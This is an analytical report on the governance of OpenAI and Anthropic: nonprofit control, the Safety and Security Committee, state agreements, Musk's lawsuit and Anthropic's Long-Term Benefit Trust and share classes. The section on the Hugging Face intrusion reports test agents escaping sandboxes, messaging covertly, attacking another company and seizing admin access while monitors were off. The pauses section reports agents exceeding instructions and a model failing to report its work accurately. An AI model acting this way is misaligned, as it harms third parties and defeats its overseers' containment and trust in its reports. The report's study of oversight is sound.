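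Musk's unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 probably did more than any letter to raise the nonprofit's stake. OpenAI rejected it, but a charity's directors would have struggled to justify accepting a $30 billion stake after an offer more than three times as large. The bid was about 29% of the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking, and the nonprofit ended up with a 26% stake. The similarity may be a coincidence, since Musk was bidding for control as well as a share of the profits.

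The bid may also explain why the nonprofit kept its power over the board. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cites that report and warns that such rights could mainly protect directors from large shareholders if the directors are really loyal to the company. OpenAI was already considering something like the May concession two months before the open letter, which is the best evidence against crediting the coalitions with the reversal.

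Investors' deadlines gave the attorneys general more leverage. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had announced that a $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025, so OpenAI had far more to lose from a delay than the two states did. The same investors also limited what the states could get. Altman said the May compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". Investors got the ordinary shares without a cap that they wanted. Most of the concessions were rules about safety decisions, board membership and reporting, which have little effect on investors unless the nonprofit stops a release.

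OpenAI had many critics at once, so it may not have been responding to any one in particular. Fortune (2025) suggested that the company retreated in the hope of shaking off regulators, safety advocates, competitors and Musk together.

The coalitions' influence is easier to see in how the terms changed between May and October. The May announcement did not require directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and it did not mention a committee with power to halt a release or the Charter's promise to help a safer competitor. The October terms included all three. Investors had no reason to ask for any of these terms, and Musk was asking the court for something different, since he claimed to have given his money on condition that OpenAI stay an open-source nonprofit. Not For Private Gain found that the final terms addressed many of the concerns in its letter of 12 May. A lawyer in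 the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

This match between requests and results does not prove influence, because the states' lawyers could have drawn the same requests from OpenAI's Charter. Still, the groups probably had only a small part in the decision to keep the nonprofit in control, and a larger part in what that control came to mean for safety. The best test would be the states' successive drafts. The groups would deserve much of the credit if the safety terms first appeared in a draft from soon after 12 May, in wording close to the letter's, but little if the terms were already in a draft from March.

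### What opposition cost the groups

In the second half of 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, including Encode AI, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Calvin wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the company had asked for a record of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

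Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas publicly. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to halt the restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious, since Musk was a wealthy competitor who had just tried to buy the nonprofit's assets. The company had accused him of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation" in its May letter to California's attorney general.

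Kwon's explanation fits Encode better than it fits groups that took no part in the lawsuit. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI asked Encode for documents about a California AI safety bill, which had nothing to do with Musk's donations. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's conduct, though he thought doing so might put his career at some risk.

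A subpoena costs a company like OpenAI very little, but it can take up weeks of a three-person organisation's time. Johnston said insurers afterwards declined to cover his group. The subpoenas may also have discouraged current employees from talking to campaigners, who cannot fully promise confidentiality if a court can order them to hand over messages. Not For Private Gain nevertheless published its assessment that November and was still reporting on OpenAI in 2026. If the subpoenas deterred other groups from getting involved, there would be no similar record of it.

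OpenAI later also appealed to the same two attorneys general. In April 2026, Kwon asked them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" and argued that his lawsuit could undermine the agreements OpenAI had reached with them the previous October, NDTV Profit reported.

### What Musk's case decided about donors

Unlike the coalitions, Musk had donated to OpenAI, giving about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI argued that this still gave him no right to sue. It said that a donor cannot enforce a charity's purpose, and that Musk had given through donor-advised funds and another charity, so the money was no longer his when OpenAI received it. It also argued that he had made an ordinary gift for general purposes, which creates no trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, similarly told Fortune that without a binding contract, a donor can no more control a charity's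 later choices than a parent can choose a grown child's career.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's first two arguments in January 2026. She relied partly on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart surgery at UCLA and sued when the university failed to appoint a qualified person. The court let the donor sue even though the attorney general could have done so. She also found that Musk kept his standing although his money had passed through intermediaries, because the funds had given it to OpenAI on his advice. She wrote that ruling otherwise would greatly reduce the enforcement of charitable trusts. This part of her ruling could matter well beyond OpenAI, because much of the giving by Anthropic's founders may also pass through donor-advised funds.

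The judge left the third argument for trial. Musk did not need to show that his gifts had a purpose different from OpenAI's own, because a gift "to support medical research" can create a trust even if the recipient is a research hospital that would have done the research anyway. But he did need to show that he had attached terms to his gifts, and the evidence on that conflicted.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to conclude that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors therefore never ruled on his allegations that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, as reported in WNYC's *Jury dismisses all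 claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Musk filed his case in August 2024, and the trust claim had a three-year time limit. He said he had discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023. Yet Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". OpenAI changed gradually, which makes a time limit especially hard on donors. A donor who sues over the first small step may be objecting to something that looks harmless, and by the time the change is plain, the limit may have passed.

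Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Other claims in the case, mostly about competition, were still undecided, so he first asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows the case into August, found neither such a judgment nor a formal notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

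So no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. The January ruling on donors helps anyone who gives money on stated conditions, but it comes from a trial judge, and other courts need not follow it. A donor who wants to rely on it should put the conditions in writing and sue within three years of learning that the charity has broken them. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, so a group that missed the donor's deadline, or never gave any money, could still ask the state to sue. But Bonta has agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, so the group would probably need to show him that OpenAI had broken its side of the agreement.

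## What power does the OpenAI Foundation hold, and has it used it?

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power over OpenAI Group, the operating company, than any investor does. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out what he obtained in return for not objecting to the restructuring, but several of its terms depend on contracts that OpenAI has not published. Most of the public evidence that the Foundation has used its power to slow a model comes from one witness at the Musk trial.

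### OpenAI's Class N stock

As long as the Foundation keeps OpenAI's Class N stock, only the Foundation can appoint directors of OpenAI Group. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain noted after the restructuring that this power is not exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director the Foundation chose, though they couldn't name the replacement. If investors removed a director for delaying a model, the Foundation could appoint someone equally cautious, but the investors would have gained some time and might have made good candidates less willing to serve.

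The stock also carries six vetoes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its charter that states its mission;
- agree to a merger or similar sale of the company, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create shares that can vote on the election of directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

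Together these block most of the ways a company can weaken a special share without changing its wording. However, the veto over new voting shares has an exception. OpenAI Group may issue Class B common stock in an acquisition, or authorise more of it, without the Foundation's consent. That exception would be unnecessary unless Class B stock carried some vote on directors, perhaps on removing them.

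None of these powers depends on the Foundation's ordinary shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) pointed out that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board. A scholar of nonprofit accountability had confused economic rights with control rights in The Conversation in February 2026, arguing that the nonprofit board had given up nearly three-quarters of its control by holding only 26% of the equity.

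The Foundation could lose control by giving up its Class N stock, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. The directors would have to defend giving it up as serving the charity's mission, and a state attorney general could challenge them in court. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If a simple majority is enough, six of those nine could give up the stock even if both directors who serve only the nonprofit voted against it.

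### The committee that can stop a release

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not what shareholders would gain or lose "or any other interest". The same rule applies to members of the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

This rule removes investors' returns from the decision, but it does not make caution the default. A director could sincerely argue that releasing a powerful medical research model sooner would benefit humanity more than delaying it. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission, according to the article in The Conversation. The older wording would have made it easier to argue that a rushed release breached the directors' duty. But the memorandum defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the change may have had no legal effect.

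The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require "mitigation measures", which may include halting a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all meetings of its board and committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety.

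OpenAI's management usually decides whether to release a model. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains. OpenAI has not revised the framework since April 2025, so it doesn't yet reflect the power over mitigations that the states negotiated for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

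OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's power could depend heavily on the contract's wording. If OpenAI needs explicit consent, it can't release a model until the committee's members have had time to study it. If silence counts as consent, OpenAI can release the model unless these part-time directors notice a problem and act. OpenAI promised that the attorney general would receive the contract but has not made it public.

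It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop training or testing, which matters because a model can do harm before it is released. The SSC's oversight covers model development, but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release.

### What the states can do

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, or a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. It must give the same notice before either headquarters leaves California. Giving up the stock is not listed by name, though it would probably count as a change of control.

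Notice gives the attorney general time to object, negotiate or go to court before the change takes effect, but not the power to veto it. He may hire experts to examine the transaction and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. If OpenAI leaves out required information, the notice does not count as filed. Even so, 21 days is a short time to examine a change at a trillion-dollar company, given that the original investigation took a year and a half.

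Regular meetings should make the attorney general less dependent on the notice. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet him every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The Foundation must also tell him before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Campaign groups are not parties to the agreement, so they would again have to persuade the attorney general to act.

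### How much is the Foundation's stake worth?

At the closing in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since then. At the end of 2025, the Foundation had $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably through the warrant. It began the year with about $14 million on hand.

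OpenAI has not announced what percentage the Foundation holds after the 2026 funding rounds. In March, the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI, 2026). If all of that bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake fell to roughly 22%. The November round, which was $15 billion according to Interfax-Ukraine, was too small to change the percentage much, but it raised the valuation to $1.25 trillion.

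| Date | Foundation's share | Value, without the warrant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | $130B | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | – | $140B | Tax filing |
| March 2026 | About 22% | About $190B | Estimate |
| November 2026 | About 22% | About $275B | Estimate, from an unconfirmed valuation |

Shares issued to employees or in acquisitions would lower both estimates. The March figure is close to the one OpenAI's lawyer gave the jury in May. She said the Foundation had assets of "roughly $200 billion", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

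A stake this large could affect how the Foundation uses its powers. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose almost $14 billion on paper, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025. Directors may not count that loss as an investor would, but a director might still count it as a loss to the mission, reasoning that $14 billion spent on curing diseases would benefit humanity.

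Selling the shares would reduce this conflict, though the Foundation would still have the warrant. Taylor presented the connection as an advantage when the restructuring closed, because a more successful company would leave the nonprofit with more to spend. The extra money would help the Foundation make grants, but it would not help it oversee the company.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter said under oath on 12 May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He added that the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that this too had ended up delaying a model. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

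This is the best evidence that the Foundation's power works in practice, but in his published remarks Kolter does not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. A two-day wait for a missing test result would show much less leverage than a two-month wait that let a competitor release first. The SSC received its authority in September 2024, so either request could have come before the restructuring agreements.

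The lack of resistance is hard to interpret. Managers may accept the committee's judgement because they know it can stop a release. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers didn't mind, in which case its leverage was small. One request that managers opposed but obeyed would be stronger evidence of leverage than several they welcomed.

The requests for data may have mattered more than the two formal requests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more directors know about a proposal, the more often they decide its outcome. A committee that keeps asking for a particular test also gives managers a reason to run it before the next review. If they do, the committee has influenced the company without delaying anything.

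Delaying a model's release is also much easier than dismissing a chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could defeat the board by threatening to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Few engineers would resign over a three-week delay. The SSC's narrower power may therefore be more useful in ordinary times than the Foundation's power to replace the whole board.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

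OpenAI slowed its work several times in the second half of 2026. In August it paused some training and evaluation connected with Astra, a model approaching the highest cyber capability level in its Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it said it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for now, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

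No published account documents a role for the SSC in any of these decisions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Neither CBS News nor NPR mentioned the committee. In an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI described the September pause as a safety decision that had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

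The committee may have pressed for some of these steps in private. Managers may also have held a model back because they expected the committee to refuse it, which would be a form of leverage. But by then OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including public alarm and a state investigation, and its managers had the authority to act on their own. Unless OpenAI releases minutes showing that the committee asked for a pause before managers decided on one, there is no good basis for crediting the Foundation.

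### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face. The incident is the hardest test so far of the Foundation's oversight because it followed two months of decisions about safety and security, the one area where the nonprofit had kept the final word.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. The timeline comes from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's disclosures, outside investigators' reports and press coverage.

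| Date in 2026 | Events | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board | A team noticed in May but did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious agent activity continued | Responders linked it to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff rebuilt it, which also happened to wipe the message board |
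| 7 July | Agents found another way to communicate at about this time | Staff resumed the cyber evaluations |
| A weekend in July | Agents took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI realised only after this that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | – |

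Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented the attack. That was harder than it looks in hindsight, because odd messages between test agents do not obviously lead to a break-in at another company. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then staff had seen agents communicate when they should not have been able to, had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and had watched agents crash a server.

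Very little is known about what the SSC did. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the message board in May, the responders' advice in June or the crash in July.

If the committee's members knew and let the tests continue, they made a serious error of judgement, and the Foundation might need to replace them. If nobody told them, the committee's legal power was useless, and a rule requiring staff to report certain incidents within a day would do more good than replacing them.

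The SSC is supposed to oversee OpenAI's safety processes, so it could have asked whether the company monitored its most dangerous cyber tests. It could have done this without supervising individual experiments or knowing anything about a particular agent. The committee's defenders could fairly say that no board committee should supervise at that level, and that part-time directors would never have spotted a message board among thousands of test runs.

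The intrusion also showed a limit of the mission-only rule, which binds directors but not the engineers who respond to incidents. If staff decide on their own to continue an evaluation, the rule may never apply. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. That rating seems too strong on this evidence, because OpenAI's directors might have considered only the mission and still misjudged the danger, or might have heard nothing until Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.

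Stopping a release would not have helped either, because the attack happened during testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models used inside the company. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower document to comply with California and European rules, and that document largely covers models it has deployed externally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower document, but the SSC may be the only body with the authority to make managers follow the broader one. OpenAI said in August that it would update the Preparedness Framework.

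### Nine directors on both boards

Critics of the Foundation most often object to the overlap between its board and the company's. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that the Foundation's governance alarmed nonprofit leaders and watchdogs more than anything else about it. Tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also serve the company, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

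The overlap matters most if the Foundation wants to replace OpenAI Group's directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting on their colleagues, and some on their own seats. The two who serve only the Foundation would need at least four of the nine to join them for a majority. OpenAI's required training on directors' two sets of duties is unlikely to change that, particularly since OpenAI Group's compliance chief helps deliver it.

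There is a reasonable case for some overlap between the two boards. A director who attends the company's meetings learns about its plans early and can question managers directly. A fully separate board would be more independent but less well informed. Observers can get information without taking on a duty to investors, and OpenAI now gives an observer's seat to both directors who serve only the Foundation.

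Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time of its 2017 grant, has held the second such seat since 9 September 2026. He has spent much of his career on AI safety, and that expertise allows him to judge more technical proposals for himself.

His appointment did less for the board's independence. The memorandum required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that someone already on both boards would leave the company's. OpenAI added a new person instead, so the number of directors on both boards stayed at nine.

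The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but called it the bare minimum. It suggested that OpenAI appointed him for publicity, since the appointment came during an uproar over the company's safety practices. Even if that was the motive, Christiano can join discussions and vote, including in ways that OpenAI's publicity staff might not like.

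### Staff, customers and an undefined phrase

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation has no publicly known employee who helps them oversee the company. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he said it did not. He described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. That may be right, but the lawyer asked about research, and Taylor might have answered differently if asked who supervises releases.

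The Foundation has an unusually strong right to OpenAI Group's resources. The company must give it the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The SSC could therefore request five engineers at any time, and a shortage of staff would reflect the Foundation's own choices more than any legal obstacle. But borrowed engineers would still depend on OpenAI's managers for their careers, so the committee would also need a few people of its own.

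Critics also object to directors' business interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. A customer's chief executive may want early access to a powerful model, but he also has a strong reason to object if it is unreliable or insecure, because his company would suffer. Being a customer is therefore weaker evidence of a bias towards speed than owning shares would be.

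The *OpenAI Report Card* raised more serious conflicts. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned Cerebras shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Shareholdings alone do not prove what the *Report Card* calls "self-dealing", because the directors may have disclosed their interests and left the room while others decided. OpenAI hasn't published its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't check.

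A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board could meet a narrow test that excludes only employees even if the other eight directors all had business ties to the company.

The phrase "safety and security" also has no public definition, although the SSC's approval right and the mission-only rule both depend on it, so whoever classifies a decision may in effect determine its outcome. Not For Private Gain cites a rumour that OpenAI used a technique in Astra that makes the model cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If the rumour is true, managers could have treated the choice as a matter of engineering and cost, which would have let directors weigh investors' returns. Treating it as a safety decision would have barred directors from considering those returns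 and required the SSC's approval.

OpenAI could reply that a strict definition would soon be out of date and that managers would look for activities just outside it. A flexible phrase also lets the SSC claim authority over dangers nobody foresaw in 2025, but only if the committee makes the final decision on what the phrase covers. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without seeing the contract.

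### What can outsiders verify?

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements and rated OpenAI's compliance with each.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Control through Class N stock; the SSC's power to require mitigations |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
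| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees and conflict-of-interest policies |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director serving only the nonprofit; the annual report |

The eight "presumed" ratings mostly mean that nobody has seen evidence of a breach. Outsiders could confirm only a quarter of the commitments, and most of those concern facts that are easy to see, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two open items.

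The *OpenAI Report Card* was harsher. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also criticised the company for dissolving four safety teams, though this took place over roughly two years, starting before the agreements. In places it overstates the agreements. It reads them as requiring the Foundation to staff and fund the SSC properly, but the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs and does not mention staff for the committee.

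The agreements require OpenAI Group to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and such a report could answer many of these questions. The first year ended in late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain when the SSC delayed models, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

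The attorneys general can demand answers that campaigners can't. Bracy wrote in July that California's office had confirmed to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition that it was investigating OpenAI. The office has since announced that it is investigating the Hugging Face attack. If it publishes details of what it finds about the SSC, they would be better evidence than either group's assessment.

### Would these powers survive a stock market listing?

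OpenAI filed paperwork for a listing in June 2026 and now plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's powers at that point, and they last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. OpenAI's current investors have no say over who joins the board, and the company could sell ordinary shares to the public without giving the buyers any say either.

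OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that it will keep this arrangement. Banks or large investors may want public shareholders to elect some of the directors, and OpenAI Group would probably need the Foundation's written approval to create shares with that right. The Foundation would also have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to end its sole right to appoint directors. It could refuse, but the nine directors who serve on both boards would be deciding whether to accept terms that might raise the value of a company they also run.

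The SSC's position is less certain. The memorandum backs the SSC's power to halt releases, and the Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change. But its approval right comes from an unpublished contract, which may have terms that apply after a listing. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights would continue.

Bracy and her coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that reviews companies' filings before they go public, to make OpenAI disclose how nonprofit control could affect investors. They also asked it to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI does so. Their argument appeals to investors' interests, because a shareholder would want to know that a committee with no duty to make money could halt the release of OpenAI's most valuable product.

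The agency has proposed requiring less disclosure from the largest companies that go public, so OpenAI may have to reveal less than the coalition hopes. Even a short prospectus would have to describe who elects the directors. If the filing also has to include OpenAI's contract with the SSC, outsiders could check whether the committee's silence counts as consent and whether its approval right continues once the shares are trading.

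## What power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, while OpenAI was still preparing to list, so Anthropic's investors have already bought shares in a company whose board they cannot choose. If legal rights matter more than money, the Trust should be one of the most influential outside bodies in AI, but its record is short and much of its governing agreement is secret. Anthropic's founders also received a powerful share of their own at the listing.

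### A purpose instead of beneficiaries

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue a trustee who neglects their interests. Anthropic instead used a purpose trust, whose trustees serve a goal, in this case the company's own stated purpose. The intended beneficiary is humanity, which cannot go to court, so someone else has to be able to enforce the trust's terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 critical reading of the company's charter, says that Anthropic and its stockholders have this right, and that most of their power over the Trust will probably come from it.

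The people the Trust is meant to restrain may therefore be able to sue its trustees. Someone needs that right, because otherwise trustees could ignore the Trust's purpose without consequence. At OpenAI, two attorneys general have this enforcement role, and neither owns shares in the company.

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who worked on the Trust's design, argue for it as an addition to the public benefit corporation in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the mission against returns, but that may not be enough, because shareholders normally elect the directors and may replace one who keeps sacrificing returns. A body that investors can neither pay nor replace can protect such a director. Anthropic likewise wrote that it wanted to give directors the right incentives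 for decisions whose consequences would reach far beyond the company.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. OpenAI's board also chose its own members before 2023. This arrangement prevents investors from appointing their allies, but it also prevents outsiders from removing a weak trustee. A trustee who often disagrees with the others could lose their seat within a year. The trust agreement may contain further rules on who can serve.

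### From one seat to a majority

In late 2023 the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, according to a spokesperson cited in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The charter in force at the time gave the Trust a second seat from July 2024 and a third from November 2024, a majority of the board. One of the other two seats belonged to investors with preferred stock and the other to holders of voting common stock.

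The Trust was slow to appoint directors. Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024. A year later the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The five directors were then Kreps, Hastings, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

Investors and common stockholders were entitled to only two of the five directors, yet three were founders or investors. One of the three, most likely company president Daniela Amodei, was therefore probably in a seat that the Trust had the right to fill. If so, the trustees had either elected her or left her in place. They may have thought highly of her, but a majority that depends on the president's vote is a poor check on management.

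The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held each seat from the charter Anthropic amended that September. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, had joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, in April. Anthropic did not announce who had chosen Liddell, so loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had. The Trust had four directors in place for some weeks that spring, until Kreps resigned on 22 May. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October.

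The vacancy left the Trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, which was not a majority. Under that charter, the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three, including Dario Amodei, had wanted to release it, Amodei would have broken the tie in favour of release. With a fourth Trust director, the delay would have won by four votes to three. On a motion to dismiss Amodei, he would have had an obvious conflict and presumably no casting vote, but a tied motion fails anyway.

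Finding a director for an AI company is difficult because many qualified people own shares in a competitor or run a business that buys from one, and loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. The trustees may also have wanted to wait for the listing. Still, only they had the power to fill the seat, and neither money nor an obstructive shareholder seems to explain why they left it empty for more than four months.

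### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it before the sale. Its explanation of the company's governance is 12 pages long, according to Toyo Keizai's *アンソロピック､公益性重視で"独特なガバナンス"の全容*. Anthropic told investors that its governance structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The structure has five classes of stock.

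| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with few other votes | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
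| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |

Founder LLC's only members are seven founders. Financial Express explains that each founder still at Anthropic gets one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and often appears in lists of its co-founders, but Protos found that he is not a member of the LLC. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more shares.

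The founders' shares carry no vote on the Trust's directors, so the founders cannot use an ordinary shareholder vote to remove a director who has delayed a product. Neither can Amazon or a public investor. In this respect the Trust's directors are safer than OpenAI's, whom other shareholders may be able to remove.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Directors in early October 2026 | Who elects them now |
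|---|---|---|---|
| Four | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust |
| Two | Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | All general votes, with the founders' share decisive |
| One | Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi | All general votes, with the founders' share decisive |

The last column assumes the board still has seven seats. One of the Trust's four seats also comes with more complicated terms than the others, so the trustees may not be entirely free to choose who fills it.

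Before the listing, investors had their own board seat, and Razavi could have sided with either the founders or the Trust's directors. Now the founders decide the election of every director the Trust does not choose. They may well keep an investor on the board, but that person would need their support to stay.

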